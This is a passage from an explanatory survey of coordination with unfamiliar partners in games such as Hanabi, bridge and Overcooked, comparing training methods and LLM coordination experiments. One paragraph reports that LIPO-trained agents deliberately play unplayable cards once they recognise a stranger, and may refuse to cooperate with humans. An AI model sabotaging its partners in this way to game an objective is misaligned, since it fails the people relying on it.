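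J(π<sub>A</sub>, π<sub>A</sub>) − λ max<sub>B</sub> J(π<sub>A</sub>, π<sub>B</sub>)

so it must play well with itself and badly with even its most compatible neighbour. The number λ sets how much the second part matters.

The restaurant game makes the differences clear. Here are three possible populations of two policies.

| Population | Entropy of the average | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Cross-play score |
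|---|---|---|---|
| Both always go to Luigi's | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One goes to Luigi's, one to Fabio's | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 |

Entropy alone cannot distinguish two agents with different habits from two that toss coins, although tossing coins loses points in self-play, which discourages it. The other two measures favour the middle row.

Even a perfect population of training partners doesn't help much in this game, because an agent that has to choose before learning anything about its partner will be right half the time whichever restaurant it picks. Training with varied partners helps if a single policy suits several of them, or if the agent has time to find out which partner it has.

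Lupu and colleagues built a game of the first kind, in which one player picks a row of a table and the other a column. Ten cells give a reward of 1. To reach eight of them, the players must match row and column exactly, but the other two share a column, so the column player can choose it without knowing which of the two rows a partner prefers. Agents trained with TrajeDi populations found this solution reliably. Agents trained with ordinary populations did only slightly better than chance with strangers, no better than agents trained alone. In Hanabi, the researchers started from Other-Play agents that averaged 23.65 in cross-play. Best responses to ordinary pools of such agents averaged 23.66, and adding TrajeDi raised this to 24.09.

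Rewarding variety can produce trivial differences. Cui and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot could score well on a measure of behavioural variety by wiggling a finger at different moments, without learning a new way to walk. TrajeDi has a setting that makes it less sensitive to isolated differences, but someone has to choose the setting's value.

LIPO has a more serious fault. An agent can lower its score with others by recognizing that its partner isn't a copy of itself and then playing badly on purpose. Cui and colleagues found that LIPO-style Hanabi agents deliberately played unplayable cards with strangers, and Charakorn and colleagues themselves warn that their agents might refuse to cooperate with a human partner. An agent trained as a best response to such agents learns to pass their identity checks, which doesn't help it play with anyone else.

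Cui and colleagues' remedy, called ADVERSITY, makes recognition useless. At every turn, the new agent may be paired with itself and receive the normal reward, or be paired with the agent it should differ from and receive the reversed reward. The program also reinterprets the earlier moves as if that partner had made them, as in off-belief learning. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) notes that ADVERSITY needs hidden information, and introduces CoMeDi for games where everything is visible. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), CoMeDi trains its agents one at a time, which is more stable than training them all together as LIPO does.

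A population may leave out a convention that matters. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) works through a game in which partners have to meet at one of four corners. One population has a policy for each corner, while another has two policies for corner A, two for corner B and none for the other corners. If α is the weight on incompatibility, LIPO's objective gives the first population a score of 36 − 48α and the second 40 − 40α. The second score is higher for every positive α, so adjusting the weight cannot make the complete set score higher.

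*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports a similar result with human partners in a cooking game. A CoMeDi population for the game contained no strategies involving tomatoes. Agents trained on it did poorly with people, and so did agents trained on a wider range of partners generated from the same population. Adding human data gave the best results.

Training on human data doesn't guarantee that an agent can play with every group's conventions either. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes Hanabi agents built from human games. With a mixed group of unfamiliar partners, these agents outscored human experts who each had more than 500 hours of experience. When the partner was another expert, though, the human experts scored clearly higher than the agents.

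### The newest Hanabi scores

Over several years, specialized methods raised the cross-play score in two-player Hanabi from 2.52 to 24.30. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) then beat that record in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with one setting changed. PPO already gives agents a small bonus for keeping their actions random. The team raised the weight on that bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 (0.08 for five players), and after training had the agents always choose their most probable action.

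| Players | Low bonus: self-play | Low bonus: cross-play | High bonus: self-play | High bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59.

The reason is easiest to see in a game with three options. Two players score 2 if both choose the first option or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. They score 1 if either player chooses the third. Against a partner who is still choosing at random, the first two options average 1/3 and the third averages 1. A large bonus keeps both players choosing nearly at random for long enough that they settle on the third option in every run. With a small bonus, they drift together towards the first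 or second option before they can settle on the third. Forkel and colleagues prove that when the bonus is above some threshold, exact training always leads to the same policy in any cooperative game, provided that the program stores a separate probability for every situation. The proof doesn't cover the Hanabi result, because a neural network doesn't store probabilities that way.

The policy that every run agrees on may be a poor one. Suppose that removing the barrier in the cat and dog game costs 8, and ending the game still pays 1. If Bob guesses correctly with probability p after seeing the animal, removing the barrier is worth

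10p − 10(1 − p) − 8 = 20p − 18

which is better than 1 only if p is above 0.95. A large bonus makes Bob too unreliable for that, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only by making the bonus so large that the agents hardly learned to play.

The record score of 24.45 was also set with partners from other runs of the same program. People learned Hanabi differently, so the score does not predict how well they would play with these agents.

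### Language models and the names of things

The methods above ignore names or scramble them. Language models read a description of the game and learned from much of the same text, so they might share a sense of which convention is natural. People use names this way, for instance when they open one spade to show spades.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests the idea in nine small games. Some models choose each move from a written description, while others write a program that plays both roles. The models are told how cross-play works and instructed to score highly in it. In the cat and dog game, models that chose their own moves averaged well below the 5 points they could have scored by removing the barrier. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean a cat, which worked when it played with copies of itself, but GPT-5.2 reasoned that "light on" naturally meant a dog.

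The researchers also asked models for the same decision 100 times and varied the wording. GPT models removed the barrier more often, and the smaller Qwen3-14B less often, when the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of on and off. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B end it even more often. None of these changes affected the possible scores. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, its rate of removing the barrier fell from about 75 per cent to 5 per cent. It seems to have acted as if a copy would share its code, but when it played Alice it always turned the light on, so the light carried no information.

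Models that wrote programs often relied on alphabetical order. In one version of Tiny Hanabi, where one player signals a card through a choice of action, they independently matched A with 1 and C with 2 and scored almost perfectly across models. Other-Play cannot use the labels, so it would have chosen a safer, lower-scoring option. In another version, the best convention matched A with 2 and C with 1. Some programs used it while others kept to alphabetical order, which lowered cross-play scores. Alphabetical order is also unreliable across languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

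Shared training data therefore gives models a common convention when one choice stands out to all of them, but different cues can favor different choices. In a game where one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher-paying lever. More capable models aren't reliably better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2, although more reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

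Giving models a short written principle, to avoid any signal that an equivalent signal could replace, helped more. Models in the cat and dog game then consistently removed the barrier. The principle reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Its drawback resembles that of off-belief learning, because models also took the safe option in games where they had time to establish a convention.

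Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, are more optimistic about full Hanabi. They tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points when the prompt listed what each player could deduce about the cards. In a test of mixed teams, the models had to track these deductions themselves. Teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, without a collapse like SAD's.

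That may be because the models had few conventions to disagree about. All these scores are below the 20.92 that level 1 of off-belief learning gets without conventions, even though Ramesh and colleagues scored more leniently than Hu and colleagues, letting teams keep their points after a third mistake. The mixed-team test also used only one pair of models, both from 2025. A stronger test would use models that play well enough to depend on conventions, and would rename the colours and numbers for one of the players.

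### What carries over to opponents

Other-Play and off-belief learning assume that the other player wants to be understood. A bridge opponent has no reason to avoid an arbitrary convention, since only their partner has to know it in advance and the agent can look it up on the convention card. An agent would usually be wrong to expect opponents to choose bids that strangers could coordinate on, the equivalent of the 0.9 lever.

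Treating opponents' calls as random is worse. In the earlier strong club example, jumping to two spades was worth 3q − 1 IMPs, where q was the chance that West had 16 or more points. An agent that ignored the opening bid would put q at about 0.1, the share of all hands that strong, and expect to lose 0.7 IMPs by jumping. It would pass and miss a gain of 2 IMPs. Ignoring the bid protects the agent from bluffs, but it also discards everything an honest bid reveals.

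Off-belief learning can be adapted because π<sub>0</sub> can be any fixed policy. A builder could have the agent interpret the opponents' calls by the system on their convention card and its partner's calls by the policy from the level below. Separate training runs would not be guaranteed to agree, since the proof covers only games in which all players share a score. Hu and colleagues (2021) leave the extension to opponents for future work.

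Population training carries over most easily to unfamiliar opponents. An agent can practise against many partnerships that use different systems, and LIPO's sabotage matters less because the members of each partnership play only with each other. But partnerships produced by training may use systems as strange as Yeh and Lin's, so the population should also include human systems. The agent should also receive a description of each partnership's system during practice, or it will learn one compromise defence to all of them.

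## Working out a partner's conventions during play

Training with many partners prepares an agent for unfamiliar ones, but the agent still has to work out what kind of partner it has. An agent trying to meet a friend at a restaurant has no chance to do this if they eat out only once, but if they eat out every week, it can see where the friend went last time and go there next.

### A list of candidates

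The traditional four-step method, which Mirsky and colleagues call type-based, assumes that the new partner behaves like one of several known policies.

1. List the candidate policies. For a bridge partner, these might be natural bidding and a strong club system.
2. Give each candidate a prior probability, such as the share of local players who use it.
3. After each action by the partner, multiply each candidate's probability by the chance that a player of that type would have acted that way. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
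4. Choose the action with the best average result, weighting each candidate by its current probability.

Suppose the agent thinks that its partner is 90 per cent likely to use natural bidding and 10 per cent likely to play a strong club. Partner opens one club, and the later play shows that partner had 17 points and only one club. A strong club player would open one club on that hand and a natural player would not. But people make mistakes, so the agent allows for a 2 per cent chance of an off-system call in either system. Step 3 gives

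natural: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

strong club: 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098

and the probability of a strong club rises to

0.098 / (0.018 + 0.098) ≈ 0.84

The opening bid alone should have lowered the agent's probability that partner was playing a strong club from 10 per cent to about 4, because by the simplified figures used earlier, natural players open one club more than twice as often as strong club players. That probability rose sharply only when partner's cards appeared. A single call during an auction is often weak evidence about partner's system.

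The answer also depends heavily on the allowance for mistakes. If it were 10 per cent instead of 2, the same deal would leave the two systems equally likely. With no allowance, the agent would be certain of a strong club after one deal, and no later evidence could change that.

Step 4 can recommend a different action from the one that suits the likeliest candidate. Say that partner has opened one club, the agent has a poor hand with a few clubs, and it now puts natural bidding at 90 per cent. Passing gains 1 IMP over replying if partner's bid is natural, but loses 10 if it is strong, because the pair may miss a game bonus. (These figures are invented.) On average, passing is worth

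0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

so the agent should reply, even though partner is nine times as likely to be a natural bidder.

### PLASTIC

The classic form of the method is PLASTIC, a 2016 algorithm that can take its candidates from an expert or learn them from past teammates. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested it with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated robot soccer. Independent developers had built the teammates, and the experiments did not ensure that new teammates resembled past ones. PLASTIC still found enough similarities between them to adapt quickly.

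PLASTIC has two versions. PLASTIC–Model learns to predict what each past teammate would do, then plans as in step 4, by simulating the game with teammates drawn from its current beliefs. PLASTIC–Policy learns a complete policy for playing with each past team and switches between these policies, which works better in games too complicated to simulate well, such as soccer. In *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*, a 2022 paper that implements PLASTIC–Policy, the agent follows the policy for the most likely team. In the example above, such an agent would pass one club and lose on average.

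*Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) presents another method, for teammates whose actions the agent cannot see. It keeps a separate estimate of the game's hidden state for each candidate. A bridge agent also needs separate estimates, because the same call suggests different cards in different systems. The method then picks at random among the candidates' recommended actions, weighting each by its candidate's probability, so in the example it would pass 90 per cent of the time.

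PLASTIC does not use Bayes' rule exactly as given in step 3. If a good model gives an action no chance at all and the teammate takes it, Bayes' rule eliminates that model for ever, while a poor model that guesses almost at random survives. Barrett and colleagues therefore multiply each model's weight by

1 − η(1 − P(action | model))

where η is at most 0.5, so one wrong prediction can at most halve the weight. They expected this to work better when none of the models is exactly right, and informal tests supported them.

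Gentler updates make the agent learn more slowly. With η at 0.5, the one club deal multiplies the weight of natural bidding by 0.51 and the weight of the strong club by 0.99. The strong club rises from 10 per cent to only 18, and partner would have to open six such hands before it passed 84 per cent. That may be too slow for bridge, where two strangers might play only two dozen deals together. A small allowance for mistakes also keeps a good model from being eliminated, and it lets the agent learn much faster.

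### Networks that learn the update

A recurrent network carries a memory from one move to the next. If it trains with many partners without being told which one it has, it must use that memory to identify its partner in order to score well. Training therefore teaches it something like steps 3 and 4 without anyone writing the formulas. Sriraman and colleagues point out that such an agent may still score less with a given partner than a specialist would, because it needs part of the game to identify the partner.

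The training partners still supply, in effect, both the list of candidates and the prior. If nine-tenths of them bid naturally, the network will begin by treating a stranger as a natural bidder. Sriraman and colleagues tested the effect of a lopsided population in a simple matching game, where self-play found some conventions much more often than others. Giving each convention equal weight in training raised the score by up to 40 per cent with test partners who were equally likely to use any of them. Fully equal weights are probably wrong for a bridge program, since real players use some systems more than others.

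A network can also work from a full record of past games instead of a compressed memory. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict what a specialist in playing with a given partner would do, based on the last five games with that partner. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with partners that had hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes. CooT averaged 68.8 points over five kitchens, compared with 56.2 for a recurrent agent trained with the same population of partners and 52.9 for a recurrent imitator that remembered only the current game.

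CooT averaged only 57 per cent of a specialist's score, and the recurrent agent slightly outscored it in one compact kitchen. But half of the 36 participants, who each played with four agents, chose CooT as the best partner.

### What adaptation costs

CooT improved over roughly its first 15 games of Overcooked with a new partner. Each of those games has hundreds of actions, while a bridge partner may make three or four calls in a deal, most of which fit several systems. Only about one hand in ten has the 16 points that would reveal a strong club directly, and there is a 36 per cent chance that partner won't hold such a hand in ten deals. Other calls give some evidence, such as a one notrump opening on 14 points, but a rare convention may not come up before the partnership ends.

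Retraining a network during play is impractical with so little evidence. When Wang and colleagues tried it with the recurrent agent, its average rose only from 56.2 to 56.3.

An agent can get more evidence by probing, which means choosing an action partly to see how the partner responds. This usually costs something. Suppose that two players match options over 20 rounds. Partner keeps choosing an option worth 4 points, but may also be willing to play one worth 10. Following partner throughout earns 80. If the agent plays the better option for three rounds without a match, and partner then switches, the remaining 17 rounds earn 170. If partner never switches, the agent gives up and earns 68. With r as the probability that partner can switch, the expected gain from probing is

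90r − 12(1 − r) = 102r − 12

so probing pays if r is above about 12 per cent. In a game of only five rounds it could never pay, because even a successful probe would leave two rounds at 10 points, the same total of 20 that the agent would get by following.

The same reasoning applies in bridge. Testing whether partner recognizes an artificial bid risks a bad result, which is hard to justify on the last deal of an evening but might be worthwhile on the first, provided that the situation will come up again. Some tests carry almost no risk, for instance when the agent has two equally good calls and partner's answer to one of them would be more informative.

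Adaptation can also fail when partner's system is not among the agent's candidates. In a common Polish system, one club shows either a modest, evenly spread hand or a strong hand of any shape. An agent whose only candidates are natural bidding and the strong club will treat some of these openings as evidence for one system and some as evidence for the other. Because the probabilities it assigns to the two systems must add up to 1, it can become very confident in one of them even though partner plays neither.

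One remedy is to add a vague "something else" to the list of candidate systems. If this candidate starts at 1 per cent and gives a 20 per cent chance to a call that both known systems would make only by mistake, its probability rises to about 9 per cent after one such call and about 50 per cent after two. The agent can then avoid artificial bids and keep its auctions short until it knows more.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues offer some support for this caution. PACE, which tries to match each new partner to one of the training partners, averaged 36.0 points, compared with 56.2 for the ordinary recurrent agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the matching misleads the agent when the partner is unlike anyone it trained with, although unstable training may also have lowered PACE's score.

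### When both partners adapt

So far the partner has kept to one policy. If both players adapt, they can fail to coordinate indefinitely. Suppose two friends want to meet for dinner, but one goes to Luigi's and the other to Fabio's. If each always goes where the other went the week before, they will swap restaurants every week and never meet. Two bridge players can make the same mistake if, after misunderstanding a one-club bid, each switches to the other's system.

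Randomness solves this slowly. If each friend switches with probability p after a failure, they meet next time if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

2p(1 − p)

This is highest, at 1/2, when p is 1/2. A rule that gives the players different roles works at once. The friend with the earlier birthday could stay while the other moves, and bridge partners could agree to follow the system of whoever has played longer. But both players need to know the rule beforehand, and strangers often don't.

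Two players can also get stuck waiting for each other to start. This may happen when both are agents trained only with fixed partners, because such agents learn that it is best to watch their partner and then follow.

### ConventionPlay

ConventionPlay is a training method meant to produce agents that can lead as well as follow. Sriraman and colleagues build it in three stages.

1. Train a population of fixed partners by self-play and sort them into conventions according to which of them score well together.
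2. Train a set of followers. Each practises with fixed partners from a random selection of conventions, always at least two but never all of them, so it can adapt only within that selection.
3. Train the final agent with both the fixed partners and the followers.

Because some followers know only some of the conventions, the agent gains by trying a valuable convention first and giving way if the partner doesn't respond. Leading would be pointless if every partner were fixed, and the agent could always insist on the best convention if every follower knew them all.

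The October 2026 version of the work has three games. In a matching game, players choose among eight options for 20 rounds, seeing only their partner's last three choices. In a rendezvous game, they move across a plane to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five manufacturing routes, and one player should fetch the next tool while the other works. Each game has versions in which the conventions are all equal in value, some differ, or all differ.

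The baselines are Fictitious Co-Play, LIPO and the other population methods described earlier, along with SyKLRBR. SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, each responding to the levels below, but doesn't limit what any follower can learn. The test partners include fixed partners, learned followers and hand-coded followers. One hand-coded follower in the matching game repeats one option until it sees the agent choose the only other option it knows, and then copies the agent.

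Each table cell gives the score of ConventionPlay (the version that sorts conventions by clustering), followed by the score of the best baseline for that test. The maximum score is 100, but when payoffs differ, many partners cannot reach it with anyone.

| Game and payoffs | Fixed partners | Learned followers | Handwritten followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, equal | 94.4, 95.6 | 85.5, 72.0 | 93.0, 94.1 |
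| Matching, partly different | 41.2, 41.8 | 50.5, 47.1 | 29.5, 27.8 |
| Matching, all different | 36.6, 37.4 | 52.6, 48.1 | 17.2, 15.9 |
| Rendezvous, equal | 91.1, 97.5 | 93.5, 94.4 | 64.9, 68.5 |
| Rendezvous, partly different | 65.8, 66.0 | 72.6, 62.9 | 39.3, 32.7 |
| Rendezvous, all different | 60.6, 56.5 | 66.1, 53.7 | 36.6, 27.9 |
| Task-Relay, equal | 83.1, 90.0 | 83.2, 82.7 | 70.8, 76.9 |
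| Task-Relay, partly different | 74.3, 81.3 | 75.1, 53.8 | 68.7, 40.2 |
| Task-Relay, all different | 44.7, 44.3 | 53.7, 14.5 | 58.6, 24.8 |

ConventionPlay beats every baseline with both kinds of follower whenever some conventions are worth more than others. The margin ranges from about 1 point to 39, and it matters because the best baseline changes from test to test and nobody could know in advance which to use. When all conventions are worth the same, leading has little benefit, and ConventionPlay trails the best baseline in seven of the nine tests by 1 to 7 points, though some of these gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs.

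With fixed partners, the scores are mostly close. ConventionPlay cannot tell at first whether a partner is fixed, so it probes and loses a little by doing so. In the matching game, with a partner committed to the least valuable option, it probed for three to six rounds before giving in, while most baselines gave in after one to three.

The waiting problem was severe in Task-Relay. With equal payoffs, the five-level version of SyKLRBR scored 87.6 with fixed partners but 8.6 with learned followers. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the low score to both players making non-committal moves while each waited for the other to commit. ConventionPlay scored about 83 with either kind of partner, so it had evidently learned to commit first.

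However, two agents that both tend to lead may coordinate poorly. In the April version of the work, Sriraman and colleagues also paired agents with copies of themselves. In the matching game with unequal payoffs, two ConventionPlay agents got 60 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 92 per cent for two SyKLRBR agents. This is probably because ConventionPlay trains with fixed partners and followers, but never with another agent that is also probing.

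These games have between five and eight conventions, and a player can try one in a few moves. A bridge system combines dozens of agreements, most of which rarely come up, so an agent could hardly test them one by one. It might do better to check a few features that predict many others, such as the meaning of a one-club opening.

### Agreeing by talking

Partners who can talk should be able to skip most of this. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could agree on a way to describe a maze. Two agents each received a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, so neither could reliably plan a route alone. They were not told how to describe the cells. They had up to 50 messages to get from start to goal, and both had to agree on every move.

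For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, first with a complete map and then with both half-maps. The main score is the share of the shortest route that the agents completed, and it can fall below zero if they end up further from the goal than they started. Another model extracted the moves from the conversations, allowing for different ways of writing coordinates.

Half of the 32 models solved the complete maps almost perfectly, and about a third did clearly worse with two half-maps. But nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves. In one conversation, a Grok-3 agent gave coordinates row first, while its partner read them column first. The row and column numbers were equal at both the start and the goal, so both readings gave the same positions there and neither agent noticed the problem at first.

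| First speaker | Second speaker | Score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| Grok-3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3-mini | 0.76 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |

Who speaks first matters. When o3 opened, it defined a coordinate system, stated where the start was and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, it explained little beyond the map symbols, and o3 partly copied its style, planning a step at a time instead of assembling the whole map. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the first message before a weaker model took over. This improved the weaker pair's results substantially, but o3 helped less the later it was brought in.

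The test's design may have widened the gap between models working alone and in pairs. A model working alone could review its whole route before submitting it, but a pair's moves counted as soon as both agents agreed. The instructions also told the agents to hurry, which may have discouraged careful explanations. The gap had almost disappeared for GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, whose few failures came from the scoring software misreading its notation. Current models are much stronger, so the finding about the first message may hold up better than any conclusion about what language models can't do.

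Bridge partners can use that lesson only before they play, because they may not explain bids to each other during the auction. An agent that discovers a disagreement at that point has to repair it with legal calls. Before the first deal, it could propose a system and settle the one or two questions most likely to cause trouble, such as what happens when an opponent interrupts Stayman.

### Adapting to opponents

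An agent has less to work out about its opponents' system, because it can read their convention card and ask about their calls. The card should also make the agent slower to revise its beliefs about that system. If the card lists one club as natural, the agent might put the chance of a strong club system at 0.1 per cent. Seeing the hand that opened one club with 17 points would then raise that chance only to about 5 per cent, and a mistake or a bluff would remain a much likelier explanation.

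The agent can still learn habits that aren't on a convention card, such as how often a pair bids on weak hands. But Barrett and colleagues note that opponents may look for ways to exploit the agent's behaviour. An opponent who realizes that the agent is learning could bid cautiously for a few deals, then bluff once the agent trusts every strong bid. The agent also cannot lead opponents to a more convenient system, as ConventionPlay leads a partner, because they gain nothing by switching.

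Opponents may also change what they do, and old evidence then becomes a burden. After 20 openings that fit natural bidding, an agent using plain Bayes' rule would need about 20 that fit a strong club just to return to its starting point. It can avoid this by moving its beliefs slightly back towards the prior after each deal:

new belief = 0.95 × updated belief + 0.05 × prior

With a prior of 10 per cent and the same 2 per cent allowance for mistakes, the probability that the partner plays a strong club now never falls below 0.5 per cent. From that minimum, one strong opening raises it to about 20 per cent and a second to about 92. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) describes an alternative from 2019 that tries to detect when a teammate's behaviour changes.

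CooT discards old information more simply, by keeping only the last five games. When Wang and colleagues switched its partner without warning, CooT took one to six games to reach its normal score with the new partner. It performed worse with a longer record, even when its partner's policy stayed the same, apparently because the early games dated from before the two had adjusted to each other.

An agent that forgets quickly is easier to fool, because an opponent can mislead it in only a couple of deals. That risk hardly exists with a partner, so an agent can reasonably learn quickly from its partner and more slowly from its opponents. It can also keep the safeguard described earlier by preparing for the opponents' strongest replies in some simulated deals, however sure it is of their habits.

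## Testing against unfamiliar partners and opponents

An agent that scores well during training may have learned to cope with unfamiliar partners and systems, or only with those it trained on. A test that changes one thing at a time can show which of these it has learned.

### Three things to vary

In bridge, a tester can vary whether the agent has trained with its partner, whether it has trained against the opponents' system, and whether it receives their convention card, which gives eight conditions. Here are invented results for one agent, in IMPs per deal, compared with a reference program playing the same seat and deals.

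| Partner | Opponents' system | Without their card | With their card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Against the unfamiliar system, the card is worth 0.30 IMPs with a familiar partner but only 0.15 with a stranger, probably because many defences work only if both partners know them. Testing only with familiar partners would have overestimated how much the card helps an agent paired with strangers.

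A new partner may also be a weaker player, and new opponents may be stronger. Comparing the agent with a reference program that faces the same players controls for much of this difference in skill. A better control is to have one rule-based program play both of the opposing systems, so that its judgement stays the same and only the agreements change. Unfamiliar partners should first play the agent's own system. Partners with a different system are a harder test, and their results should go in a separate column.

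Withholding the convention card would break the Laws in a real match, but in this test it shows how much the agent depends on the card. The opponents should have the agent's card in all eight conditions. Otherwise, the agent may win because they don't know its conventions.

The card also has to be accurate. BEN's explanations on BBO may not match its bidding, and Bridge Base Online's *About the Free USA Inter-State Robot Individual* (2025) tells players to take them "with a grain of salt". If an agent does badly with an inaccurate card, the card may be the cause. A tester can check the card by comparing each entry with the hands on which the opponents made that call.

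### Holding out whole systems

Lockhart and colleagues tested their agents on 10,000 new deals, using a bidding system the agents had already encountered. Such a test shows that an agent can bid hands it has never seen. To show that it can also cope with new agreements, the builder has to exclude every deal bid in at least one bidding system from training and from the trials used to choose settings.

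An unfamiliar system is a weaker test if it resembles the systems an agent trained against. A fourth strong club system will contain little that is new to an agent that has trained against three others, but it would be much harder for one that has met only natural bidding. A careful report would give separate scores for new combinations of known conventions and for kinds of convention the agent has never met. The builder can also leave out each family of systems in turn and retrain. With five families this means five training runs, which take a lot of computation, but the result then doesn't depend on a lucky choice of which family to leave out.

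A method that takes less work is to invent a system by swapping the meanings of two calls, so that two hearts shows spades and two spades shows hearts, and to change the card to match. An agent that uses the card should play almost as well as before. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* similarly permutes the signals in one of its small convention games, and classes the result as the harder version.

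### Reading a cross-play matrix

The square table of scores described at the start is called a cross-play matrix. If J<sub>ij</sub> is the score when agent i takes the first seat and agent j the second, the averages for S agents are

self-play = (1/S) Σ<sub>i</sub> J<sub>ii</sub>

cross-play = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> J<sub>ij</sub>

and the difference between them measures how much the agents lose with partners they did not train with. Here is an invented matrix for Hanabi.

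| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 24 | 22 | 21 | 3 |
| **B** | 22 | 23 | 22 | 4 |
| **C** | 21 | 22 | 24 | 2 |
| **D** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

Self-play averages 23.75 and cross-play 12.3, but no cross-play pair scores close to 12. Three of the agents cooperate well with each other, and D cooperates badly with all three. Four agents that all cooperated rather poorly with each other could produce the same average, but they would need a different remedy. The worst score (2) and the range (2 to 22) distinguish these cases. The average also depends on how many agents like D the tester includes, whereas one is enough to set the worst score.

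An agent's worst score across partners is partly bad luck, because it is the lowest of many noisy averages. Suppose an agent does equally well with 20 bridge partners, and each average has a standard error of 0.2 IMPs. The lowest of the 20 will typically be about 0.37 IMPs below the agent's true average. The tester should therefore find the worst partner on one set of deals and measure the agent's score with that partner again on another set.

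Error bars on the cross-play average are also easy to get wrong. In one version of the program that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. Those three take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, so treating the 28 scores as independent would count the same weak agents repeatedly. Wolski and colleagues instead use each agent in only one pairing when they estimate the error, which leaves four scores from eight agents. They also recommend training many agents because cross-play scores tend to fall into clusters, and a small sample can miss a cluster.

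A high cross-play score is weak evidence that agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners if the game has only one good convention. The original version of Tiny Hanabi has a single best policy for partners who train together, so separately trained agents could agree just by each finding it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* changes the payoffs so that two policies are equally good.

### Duplicate scoring

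Duplicate scoring, the method of the team matches described earlier, removes most of the luck of the deal by having both sides play the same cards. Lockhart and colleagues write S(pqrs) for North–South's score when p, q, r and s sit North, East, South and West. With a for the agent and w for WBridge5, the agent's result as a team on one deal is

IMP(S(awaw) − S(wawa))

where IMP converts the difference in points. If North–South can make four spades and both teams bid it, each scores 420 with those cards and the result is 0. Without the replay, the agent would have gained 420 points merely for being dealt the better hands.

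To test an agent with a stranger, only one seat should change. If p is the partner, o an opponent and r the reference program, the result with the agent sitting North is

IMP(S(aopo) − S(ropo))

and the tester repeats the deal with the agent in the other seats. Some luck remains. One program may bid a close game and the other stop short, and whether the game makes can depend on where a single king lies. Only more deals will average that out.

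### How many deals a test needs

The standard error of an average over n deals is σ/√n, where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the results on single deals. Lockhart and colleagues report a standard error of 0.05 IMPs for their best team over 10,000 deals, so

σ = 0.05 × √10,000 = 5 IMPs

Ginsberg's figure of about 25 IMPs over 20 deals, quoted earlier, gives a similar spread of 5.6. For a difference of d IMPs a deal to equal two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for ruling out luck, a test needs

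n = (2σ/d)²

deals. A true difference of exactly that size would still miss the threshold half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the measured result as to raise it. The last column below gives the number of deals needed for an 80 per cent chance of reaching it.

| True difference (IMPs a deal) | Deals for two standard errors | Deals for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 810 |
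| 0.1 | 10,000 | 20,200 |

Comparisons between conditions need more deals. In the first table, the card was worth 0.15 IMPs less with a stranger than with a familiar partner. That difference combines four averages, so its standard error is twice that of each average. It would take about 17,800 deals in each condition for the difference to reach two standard errors. Using the same deals in every condition should reduce that number, because some of the luck cancels out.

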